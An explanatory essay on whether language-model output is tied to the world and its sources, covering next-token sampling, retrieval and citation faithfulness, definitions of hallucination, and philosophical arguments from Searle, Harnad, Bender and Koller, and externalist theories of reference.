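# Whether language model output is tied to the world and to its sources

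## What a language model works from, and what its text could be tied to

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text and usually train further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots and AI search engines run on these models. Much of their output consists of statements about people, places and events, and some of it cites web pages, articles or books. Philosophers ask whether the words in that output are about anything. Computer scientists measure how often the statements are false and how often the citations fail. Both groups use the word "grounding", but they mean quite different things by it.

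In an invented example, a user asks an AI search engine when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and it returns "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889 [2]". The number refers to the second of three web pages listed under the answer.

### How a model produces the sentence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how training adjusts the weights, the numbers that control this arithmetic. The network estimates a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure compares the estimate with the token that came next in the human text, then adjusts the weights to make that token more probable in that context. Words that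 occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that lie close together.

When the model answers a user, the weights stay fixed. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower was completed in", the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the "temperature", which the operator can set. Suppose that only three continuations have scores high enough to matter: 5 for "1889", 3 for "1887" (the year construction began) and 2 for "March". At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 percent. At 0.5, they are about 98, 2 and well under 1 percent. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next token. At a temperature of 1, the model would therefore give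 the wrong year about one time in nine, with no change to its weights or the question. When the model itself supplies the reference number, it generates that number by the same procedure.

Between the first round of training and release, developers fine-tune the model. In a common scheme, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its scores guide further changes to the weights. In other schemes, an AI model rates the answers, or a program checks the final answer against a known one. A later section discusses how far this training favours true statements. Rewarding correct answers does not necessarily improve citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents with the models they started from. Developers had trained the agents with rewards for verifiably correct answers, but the rewards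 included no term for where a sentence came from. The paper measured how often a model added a citation to a claim it already had from memory. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the difference could not be distinguished from zero, and in the twelfth the rate rose by 3 points.

### Weights and context

When a language model writes, it works from its weights and its context. What it can state from its weights, without a document in the context, is called parametric memory. The context contains the user's question, any instructions from the operator, the part of the answer already written, and whatever else the surrounding software has put there. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches the web or a database and adds the passages it finds to the context, so the network computes its next-token probabilities with those passages as part of the input.

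The model cannot see the tower, and its weights hold no index linking the date 1889 to the training pages where it occurred. It cannot consult page 2 unless the text of that page is in the context. Many current systems can run searches, execute code or take in photographs, which gives them more to work from, but the results still reach the model as additional context.

The model's connection with the tower is therefore indirect, but this is a weaker objection than it may seem. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books, diagrams and instruments, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in a blog post on the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (*Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, February 2026). Human text bears traces of the world because its writers live in the world, and a model trained on the text picks up some of those traces. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede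 that a model's complete dependence on such intermediaries makes it very different from an animal.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) classifies the ways a system can produce reference numbers by when the search takes place. Some systems write the whole answer from memory and then search for a page to cite. Others retrieve pages, write an answer with those pages in the context, and run a separate search for citations afterwards. In both designs, the number gives no information about how the model produced the answer. A system can also have the model write the answer and the numbers together, with the pages in the context. The citation may then reflect what the model used, but this is not guaranteed.

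### Six questions about one sentence

A reader could ask six separate things about the sentence on the Eiffel Tower.

- Reference: does the name "the Eiffel Tower", in this output, refer to the tower in Paris?
- Internal state: does some pattern of activity inside the network track the tower?
- Truth: did builders complete the tower in 1889?
- Existence: is there a source 2?
- Support: would someone who read source 2 have to accept the claim as part of its content?
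- Provenance: did the model take the date from source 2?

The last four are the easiest to pull apart, because small changes to the case alter one answer and leave others alone.

| Case | True? | Source exists? | Source supports it? | Date came from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page 2 gives 1889 and the model takes the date from there | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Page 2 has a misprint, 1887, and the model repeats it | no | yes | yes | yes |
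| Page 2 gives 1889, but the model produced the date from memory | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Page 2 mentions only that visitors to the 1889 world's fair climbed the tower, and the model takes the year from there | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Page 2 reviews the tower's restaurant | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Source 2" is a book that nobody wrote | yes | no | no | no |

The misprint example shows that a perfect citation does not guarantee that a sentence is true. The page exists and supports the sentence, and the model relied on it, but the sentence is false. In the world's fair example, by contrast, the date is right and the model did use the page, but a reader who checks the page will find only that the tower was standing by 1889.

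The hardest case to detect is one in which the model already had the date in its parametric memory and cites a document that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. In their example, a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It may cite a document because it drew the answer from there, or because the document agrees with what its memory had already supplied. It may also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" occurs in it. A reader can see that the last citation is wrong, but the first two are identical, so checking the source can't separate them. An experimenter who can rerun the system can change the date on page 2 to 1925, ask again, and see whether the answer changes. In Wallat and colleagues' experiment, up to 57 percent of citations were post-rationalised.

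The book that nobody wrote is a fabricated reference. A source that does not exist can neither support a claim nor be where the claim came from, so when the answer to the first question is no, the answers to the other two are also no. The date can still be correct even though the book does not exist.

Separating reference from the internal state takes a less ordinary example, such as a photocopy of page 2. The words on the copy refer to the tower because the person who wrote the page was referring to it, and the copy is as true and as well supported as the original. Yet nobody would expect the photocopier to have an internal state that tracks the tower. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the related point that a copy takes its meaning from a human author, whereas a language model mostly produces sentences that no particular person has written, so it is harder to settle where their meaning comes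 from.

If ants crawling over sand happened to trace the same sentence, reference would be missing as well. Coelho Mollo and Millière count such marks as meaningless in themselves. A passer-by who read them as English would still form a true belief about the tower, and page 2 would still support it. Some philosophers think a language model's output is like the ants' tracks, and others think it is closer to the photocopy.

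Experiments can provide some evidence about a model's internal state. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, researchers at the company found a combination of artificial neurons in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when the input mentions or shows the Golden Gate Bridge. They altered the model's internal activity so that it constantly brought up the bridge. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, took up the experiment with an open model, using the Eiffel Tower instead. Such a pattern is clearly associated with words and pictures of a landmark, but whether it is about the landmark itself or only about the words and pictures is a separate question.

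### Five senses of "grounding"

These questions are hard to discuss partly because people have used "grounding" to name a possible answer to nearly all of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of the word.

- Referential grounding connects a word or an internal state with the thing in the world that it is about, as the name "Paris" and a map of Paris both connect with the city. It bears on reference and the internal state.
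- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word with traces of perception and movement in the same system, as "football" may connect with the sight of a pitch and the motion of a kick. It bears on the internal state, in particular for models that also train on images.
- Relational grounding connects a word with other words, as "bachelor" with "unmarried". It bears on the internal state too, as the rival explanation: perhaps the network tracks only the company that the tower's name keeps in text.
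- Communicative grounding is the work by which two speakers make sure they mean the same thing. It bears on reference, for instance when the user had the replica in Las Vegas in mind.
- Epistemic grounding connects language with a store of information. It bears on truth, existence, support and provenance.

Coelho Mollo and Millière then argue by elimination that only referential grounding can give a model's words meaning of their own. They allow a small exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences those words license. The other four kinds of grounding tie one representation to another. If a database holds the entry "Eiffel Tower: 1889", someone still has to explain how the entry comes to be about a tower. An engineer can therefore say that retrieval "grounds" an answer while a philosopher denies that the model's words are grounded at all, and neither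 is wrong, because the engineer means epistemic grounding and the philosopher means referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the epistemic sense to both retrieved text and knowledge in the weights, so it is too broad for tracing provenance, which requires knowing which of the two supplied the date.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that the referential sense of grounding is the relevant one, but doubts that any language model could be grounded in that sense. In Cojocariu's view, living creatures connect with the world through encounters before they have language, while a fine-tuned model has only a second-hand connection, through the people who rated its answers. This objection is hard to weigh against evidence because Cojocariu also holds that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of words.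 A later section discusses what an internal state would need in order to be about the tower.

### Why "hallucination" is too coarse

"Hallucination", the usual word for faults in a model's output, has had several meanings. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on machine translation, where it described translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. Later writers used it for fluent falsehoods in general. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is given a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes's address at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while a researcher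 who works on factual questions might not.

The misprinted page about the tower also shows that a model's output can agree with its source without being accurate. A model that repeats the page's date of 1887 is wrong, while one that outputs the correct date, 1889, contradicts the page.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes reserving "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the context or with the training data, and treating factual error separately. In one of its examples, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 that was false, but it matched the training data, so the paper does not count it as a hallucination. In another, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars. A model that answers "Paris" when asked what the document says has hallucinated, even though the Games took place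 in Paris. The distinction is useful, but researchers still define the terms differently. An "extrinsic" hallucination used to mean a statement that nobody could verify from the source document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that Bang and colleagues redefined it as one that the training data do not support. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects to the other common division, between unfaithful and unfactual output, because it confuses the cause of an error with the standard for judging it.

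Liu and colleagues try to fit all of these uses into one definition. Whoever runs a test must specify a reference world (a document, a database, the actual facts), what part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output hallucinates if at least one claim in it is false by that standard. This makes a test's assumptions explicit, and would give some meaning to claims that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", the kind of figure Liu and colleagues complain about. But the definition covers only claims that a user can observe in the output. The sentence with a post-rationalised citation therefore contains no error, unless we read the citation number as a claim about where the date came from.

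The remedies differ as well. As Bang and colleagues observe, a model that declines to answer when it has little stored information on the subject will produce fewer fabrications without gaining any knowledge. Retrieval can supply the missing knowledge, but it also puts a page in the context that the model can cite whether or not the date came from that page.

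## The argument that text alone cannot supply meaning

Several philosophers and linguists would deny that the name "the Eiffel Tower" means anything to a language model that produces it. They argue, roughly, that the model has only ever processed symbols, not the things those symbols describe. John Searle made an early version of this argument in 1980. Later writers changed its premises, so a reply that works against one version can fail against another.

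### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against some researchers' claim that a program that answered questions about short stories literally understood them. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A program with stored information about restaurants can answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, even though that isn't in the story.

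Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to match characters by shape alone and choose which ones to hand out in response. The people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the characters he returns "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program understands none either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

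SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university course notes, gives the argument in a formal version, which comes down to this:

1. Programs are purely formal: they work on symbols according to their shape (syntax).
2. Minds have contents: thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics.

Therefore no program is sufficient by itself for a mind. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which the notes support with the point that the same system of symbols can be interpreted in infinitely many ways.

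The best-known objection is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. This reply is less decisive than Searle thinks, because it assumes that if something inside the man understood Chinese, the man would too, and a defender of the objection has no reason to grant that.

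Searle extended his argument to neural networks. As *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) recounts, he replaced the room with a "Chinese gym" in which many people pass symbols around, and claimed that neither the people nor the gym would learn what the symbols meant. If so, the argument also covers language models, since people could in principle do their arithmetic on paper. But it would cover them whatever they had trained on, because Searle's objection is to programs in general and text is only his example.

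### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad narrowed the complaint in 1990. He asked how symbols could have meaning for the system itself, rather than meaning that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", in the words that *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes. His illustration is a person who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters that the person can't read. The reasoning can be set out as follows:

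1. A purely symbolic system has nothing to explain a symbol with except other symbols.
2. An explanation in symbols helps only someone who already knows what some of them mean.
3. The system does not start out knowing what any of them mean.

Therefore the symbols mean nothing to the system, unless something other than symbols connects some of them with the world. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which also points to a way out. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) notes that the regress stops if the reader already knows enough of the words, and examines how large that starting vocabulary has to be. Someone who can recognise iron and towers by sight can learn from a book that Gustave Eiffel's company built an iron tower.

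Harnad's problem has a possible solution, while Searle's applies to any program. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, Harnad was criticizing only symbolic AI and expected that connecting symbols to neural networks could solve the problem. The networks would supply copies of how things look or sound and pick out the features that members of a category share. A language model is a neural network, but it can pick out features only from text.

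### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied the argument to language models and made it an argument about learning. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation, M, between forms and communicative intents. M consists of pairs (e, i), where i is an intent that a speaker can use the expression e to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Intents are about things outside language, such as a window the speaker wants someone to open. Bender and Koller also recognise a conventional meaning, which stays constant across all uses of an expression, but this too must connect with something outside language, since people must be able to test it for truth.

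In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that, and A may be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know which things "bear" and "stick" refer to, so it fails to give A useful instructions.

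1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. A learner cannot work out a relation from data that contain only one side of it.

Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning. Premise 3 is new, and it makes the argument riskier than Searle's. Searle allowed that the man in the room might give perfect answers, but Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They tried the bear message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

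As a forecast about bears, this has held up poorly, since a chatbot in 2026 will give sensible advice. Bender and Koller offer two defences. The first is that people always have new things to communicate, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes there is nothing between memorising replies and grasping meaning, but a network that generalises across sentences seems to fall between the two. The second, better defence is that the argument covers only systems trained solely to predict strings. Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from data in which people have marked how texts relate to each other. Developers fine-tune chatbots on people's ratings and on checked answers, so a chatbot's success does not strictly refute premise 3.

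It is also unclear what would refute the argument. Bender and Koller discuss systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. They write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. A defender could say the same of almost any other test once a model passes it.

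### Parrots and intentions

In 2021 Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave the sceptical view its slogan in the title of a paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, describe the charge as being about intention: a system trained only to predict sequences cannot reach the intentions of the people who wrote its training text, and intends nothing by what it produces. That amounts to one more premise for the octopus argument:

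4. A system that produces a string because the string is probable does not mean anything by it.

This premise concerns producing a sentence, whereas Bender and Koller's first three concerned what a model can learn. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates the issue to a distinction between linguistic meaning, which belongs to the words, and speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to convey with them. The words on a photocopied page have linguistic meaning even though the photocopier doesn't intend to convey anything. Someone could therefore accept that a model is a parrot and still think that its sentence about the Eiffel Tower refers to the actual tower.

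The mistakes of early models lent support to the slogan. Potts, Icard and colleagues wrote in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that even the best models of the time always lapsed into incoherence that suggested parrots, though they thought it might be premature to rule out understanding in future models. Such incoherence has since become rare, but premise 4 never depended on it. Piantadosi and Hill attack the premise more directly. They argue that a model's sentences express something because structured internal states cause them, and they think models probably do a rudimentary kind of planning. Later sections discuss whether these internal states are about the world.

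### What a learner can recover from assertions

Bender and Koller's programming example gave the argument a form that mathematicians could check. They say that a language model trained on all the Java code on a public website, without ever seeing a program run, could not learn what the programs do. But public code includes tests, and test lines such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" reveal something about values. Bender and Koller grant this only for a learner whose developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret tests.

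Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether even an unlimited supply of such assertions would be enough. Their learner can query an oracle with two expressions and a context (the text around them), and the oracle returns whether the two have the same value there. The learner must use these answers to build a representation of each expression. It succeeds if a separate program, with no access to the oracle, can always tell from two representations whether the expressions are equal in a given context.

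The learner can do this for any strongly transparent language, meaning one in which an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Simple arithmetic is an example, since "2+6" is 8 wherever it occurs. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order, querying the oracle about each, until it finds one with the same value, perhaps "8". It then records that string's position in the order. "5+3" gets the same position, so the separate program can determine that the two are equal.

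The guarantee fails once an expression's value can change with context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small programming languages that differ only in the value of a hidden number, M. Each program contains a written-out number n and a function that returns True if n is less than M. Suppose the learner asks whether the function is equivalent to True when n is 5, 100 and 1,000,000, and the answer is always yes. M could still be either infinite or 1,000,001, and the function would return different results for these two values when n is 2,000,000. More questions only move the problem to larger numbers, so no finite number of them is enough. English also has expressions whose value depends on context, such as "it" and "the number", and Merrill and colleagues expect the result to carry over, but they do not prove it.

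The impossibility result is weaker support for the octopus argument than it looks. It assumes that the learner must never make an error and that the programs have no upper limit on n. With a limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, as explained in a footnote to the paper. More importantly, being able to see and act would not help. A person who ran the programs on a real computer would also see only finitely many results, so they could not tell an infinite M from a very large one either.

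The positive result covers only whether expressions are equal. A learner that assigns "2+6" and "8" the same position represents them as equal, but the procedure does not link either expression to the number eight. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is the object in the world that an expression refers to, a system without grounding plainly lacks it. They were testing Bender and Koller's further claim that such a system could not even imitate understanding.

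### Meaning as a network of concepts

Researchers have not settled whether text alone can supply meaning. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Some who disagree with the sceptics accept that the model has only text and argue that text is enough. Others argue that reference comes from a community of speakers, or that only research on a model's internal states can decide the question. Later sections discuss these last two replies.

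Piantadosi and Hill deny premise 1 of the octopus argument. They point out that "justice" and "wit" are meaningful although there is no object to point to, and that anyone can understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exist. Even for concrete words, the objects do not seem to determine the concept. A country could issue postage stamps made of glass, or stamps too small to see, and people would still recognise them as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to letters to get the letters delivered. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" consists mainly in its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery.

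Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can convey such relations because human concepts shaped the text. They compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also cite studies in which models trained on text recovered much of the structure of colour space and could match that structure to real colours after a few examples.

They concede that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. But people who did not know that water is H2O also lacked part of the concept of water, and the word "water" still meant something to them. This is a good reply to the claim that words mean nothing at all to the octopus. It doesn't show that the octopus could find a coconut, and it is weaker for names than for words like "justice", because a reader mostly wants the name "the Eiffel Tower" to pick out one particular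 tower.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the further difficulty that even theories that explain meaning by inference need some contact with the world, for instance in the step from seeing a cat to saying "this is a cat". The studies of colour suggest that a few examples might be enough to link the remaining words to the world. If so, a language model is in roughly the position of Harnad's dictionary reader, missing only a small starting vocabulary, which would be a much smaller gap than Bender and Koller describe.

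### Entailment from probabilities

Another reply goes after premise 3, with a proof that one part of meaning can be recovered from text. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true, as "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, begin with an artificial speaker who picks sentences at random from those it believes. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text starts with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y exactly when

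p(xy) = p(xx)

After saying "John has two cats", this speaker is as likely to say "John has a cat" next as to repeat the first sentence, because both are true in every situation where it would have said the first. "John has a dog" is less likely, because it is false in some of those situations.

People do not talk like this, so the proof goes on to speakers who try to be informative and brief. With $ for the end of a text, the condition becomes

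p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x, and the right side makes the same comparison with y in place of x. The two sides are equal when y adds as little to x as it adds to itself.

This is hard to do in practice. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that counting sentences in a corpus would work for four-word sentences if the corpus had about 10 billion sentences, roughly the training data of GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as many. A language model might do better because it can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models up to Llama 2. The resulting scores separated entailed sentences from others well above chance, and models that predicted text better generally did better at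 this too. But on the broad test sets, entailed sentences were more likely to follow the sentences that entailed them, whereas the theory predicted they would be less likely. This is probably because people repeat themselves, to explain or to sum up, far more than the concise speakers the theory assumes. The probabilities therefore do carry information about entailment, but anyone relying on the theory alone would have interpreted most of it the wrong way round.

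Even a perfect result would not let the octopus connect words to things, because entailment is a relation between sentences. In the proof, each sentence stands for the set of possible situations in which it is true, and sentence x entails sentence y if x's set lies inside y's. If we shuffle the situations in the same way for every sentence, each sentence becomes true in different circumstances, but all the entailments stay the same. An octopus that knew every entailment in English would know that every coconut is a fruit, but not which things are coconuts. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen claim only that an ideal model captures meaning in the sense of entailment. If meaning is entailment, they have shown that form can supply it, but Bender and Koller meant something else by "meaning".

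### Circumvented, not solved

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that models do well and deny that this solves Harnad's problem. In their view, models circumvent it by working on text that people have already grounded. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People ground their words by perceiving things, acting on them, and answering to others for what they say.
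2. A model does none of this and has access only to what people have produced.
3. Patterns in grounded text reflect the world without giving the system that learns them any grounding of its own.

A model's apparent grasp of meaning therefore comes from people. In the paper's diagrams, an arrow labelled "experience" runs from people to the world, but no such arrow starts from the model. The model's output becomes a claim about the world only when a user interprets it. Floridi and colleagues reply to Piantadosi and Hill that a model may well reproduce the relations among human concepts, but that in people those relations rest on perception and social practice.

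This version of the argument depends on premise 3, which the diagrams do not prove. They leave out the arrow because Floridi and colleagues already hold that contact through text does not count. Elsewhere, Floridi and colleagues allow that reliable documents can connect a human author with Paris, even if the author has never been there. A defender of language models will ask why documents can't do the same for a model. Floridi and colleagues would answer that a human reader also perceives and takes responsibility, but they would then have to show that reference requires those things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) starts from much the same picture but suggests the opposite conclusion, that the right patterns of co-occurrence are enough to ground a model's output if those patterns have the right causes. It offers this as an idea to take seriously but does not develop it.

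Floridi and colleagues also infer that hallucination is unavoidable, because a system without grounding can't distinguish plausible patterns from true claims. That doesn't follow from the lack of grounding alone, since a photocopier has no grounding either and doesn't invent anything. Their definition counts any output as a hallucination if reliable content for the task does not support it. By that definition, a payment company's support chatbot hallucinates when it correctly answers a programming question, and more contact with the world would not prevent this.

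### Models trained on images

Many current models train on images as well as text, and versions of the argument differ on what that changes. Bender and Koller expect a model trained on English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing connecting the two, to fail when asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. But if the training data pair the pictures with words, premise 2 of their argument is false, and they accept that a model could then learn meaning to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. The octopus argument in its original form doesn't apply to such a model. Harnad called for a link between symbols and perception, and pictures provide at least part of one.

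According to *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), Searle held that cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese", since their signals reach the program as further symbols. Floridi and colleagues similarly treat a photograph as more human-made content, and extend the point to robots, which in their view process sensor data without experiencing anything. They cite work by Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) in which models trained on images differed from people in sensitivity to what objects can be used for.

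However, that finding is evidence of a difference in degree, and the objection to representations would also apply to humans. The human eye turns light into signals, and the brain has only those signals to work with. If the robot's lack of experience disqualifies it, then the dispute is now about consciousness rather than text. Floridi and colleagues themselves call it contentious whether a sufficiently sophisticated connection with the world could ever amount to grounding.

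Pictures alone do not settle what a name refers to. A photograph can connect the words "Eiffel Tower" with a shape, but the replica in Las Vegas has much the same shape. The name refers to the tower in Paris because of how people have used it.

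## How a model's words could refer to things through human use

Someone who has only heard a friend mention the Eiffel Tower can still use the name to ask how old it is. Many philosophers explain this by externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends on the history of its use and the community that uses it, not on what the speaker knows. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued for it against an older theory, which held that a name refers to whatever fits the information a speaker associates with it. The older theory gives little reason to think a language model's words refer to anything, at least if we doubt that the model knows anything. Externalism is more promising, because models learn mostly from text by people whose words already referred to things.

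### The same sentence from Luke and from ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two identical strings of words. Ants crawling through sand happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same words in a text message. The ants' marks aren't about anyone. Luke's message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved that result, but it can be false about Peano only if the name "Peano" in it refers to him.

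All Luke knows about Peano comes from one sentence he has read, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". On the older theory, his word "Peano" should refer to whoever proved this. That was Gödel, so Luke's message would be true, which seems wrong. A defender of the older theory might say that Luke can fall back on a better description, such as "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen reply, following Kripke, that Luke's message would still be about Peano even if both men's contemporaries had called them "Georg Kreisel" and later writers had introduced the names we know.

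In Putnam's best-known example, Twin Earth is an imaginary planet that looks exactly like ours, but the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone knew the chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because each community had used it for the liquid around it. In another example, a person who can't tell elms from beeches points to an elm and says "This is a beech". The statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when this person uses it. Putnam's explanation is partly that ordinary speakers defer to experts about which trees the word refers to.

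A language model trained on the sentence that Luke read would be in a similar position to his. Mandelkern and Linzen agree with critics that strings of symbols alone don't determine what they refer to, but they deny that the model has only strings. The strings in its training data have histories that connect them with Peano, water and beeches. These fix what the words refer to, even if the model has no access to the histories. Luke likewise refers to Peano even though he is mistaken about the history of the name.

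This is at most a partial answer to the octopus argument. Bender and Koller asked whether a system could learn what words mean from text alone, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the words it produces refer. Someone could hold that the octopus never learns which things are coconuts but that its word "coconut" still refers to them. Mandelkern and Linzen also set aside whether the model itself refers to anything, as a speaker does. Their argument assumes externalism, which some linguists reject. Baggio and Murphy have written a rejoinder from the opposing view, internalism.

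### Whether a model belongs to the speech community

Luke's message refers to Peano because Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. For Mandelkern and Linzen, the main question is whether a language model belongs too, and they leave it open. Chatbots seem more like Luke than the ants because they take part in conversation in fairly ordinary ways, but this is only initial evidence that they belong.

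One objection is that members of a community have to draw the usual inferences from a word. A person who can't recognise an elm still knows that an elm is a tree. But these inferences depend on connections between words, which are what a language model is best placed to learn.

The objection that a speaker must intend to refer is harder to answer. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a strong version, on which speakers must intend a name to refer to whoever fits their beliefs. Luke intends "Peano" to refer to whoever proved incompleteness, but the name still refers to Peano. On a weaker and more plausible version, speakers must intend a word to refer to whatever it refers to in their community. This intention would have to be implicit, since small children use names successfully but could not explain it. Ants clearly don't have such an intention. Whether a language model could have one depends on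 what intending involves, and some would say it requires consciousness or goals of one's own.

According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the philosopher Gary Ostertag argues that models do not intend to refer in line with their community. They also cite Ostertag and Lisa Titus for the broader sceptical view that a model's words never acquire the connections with things that meaning requires. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves advise against holding models to a higher standard than children.

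They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it well. If he writes that Peano proved incompleteness, most people would presumably say he has referred to Peano. This is a good argument that isolation from things does not prevent reference. It is weaker evidence that a language model's words refer, because Izzy is a human who asks to be let out, and that may be why we count him as a member of our community.

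### Design in place of intention

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Koch tries to answer the objection about intentions while assuming that models have no mental states at all. The answer relies on Kripke's description of how names spread. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes along a chain of speakers to people who have never met the person. Kripke added that to join the chain, a speaker must intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who hears of Napoleon and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has not joined the chain.

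According to Koch, this condition matters only because it makes later uses of the name continue earlier ones. People need the intention when they first learn a name. Afterwards they use the name automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. Training can provide the same continuity in a model. Developers build the network to use words as the people who wrote its training text did, and a network without intentions can't decide to give the name to something else. Koch extends the argument to words like "gold", "tiger" and "money", which people can introduce by pointing to examples and then pass on as they do names.

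A user can tell a chatbot that "Napoleon" is now the name of an aardvark, and it will use the name that way for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot has picked up this new use from the user, so the case is not a counterexample. Koch allows that a model can acquire reference in one chat that does not carry over to others.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects to Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts do. For example, a person who calls a beach ball red can see it, but a text-only model cannot. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that the model only has to continue people's practice of using the name. It need not use the same mechanism or do everything else people do with words. This reply seems right, since Luke could not have picked out Peano either.

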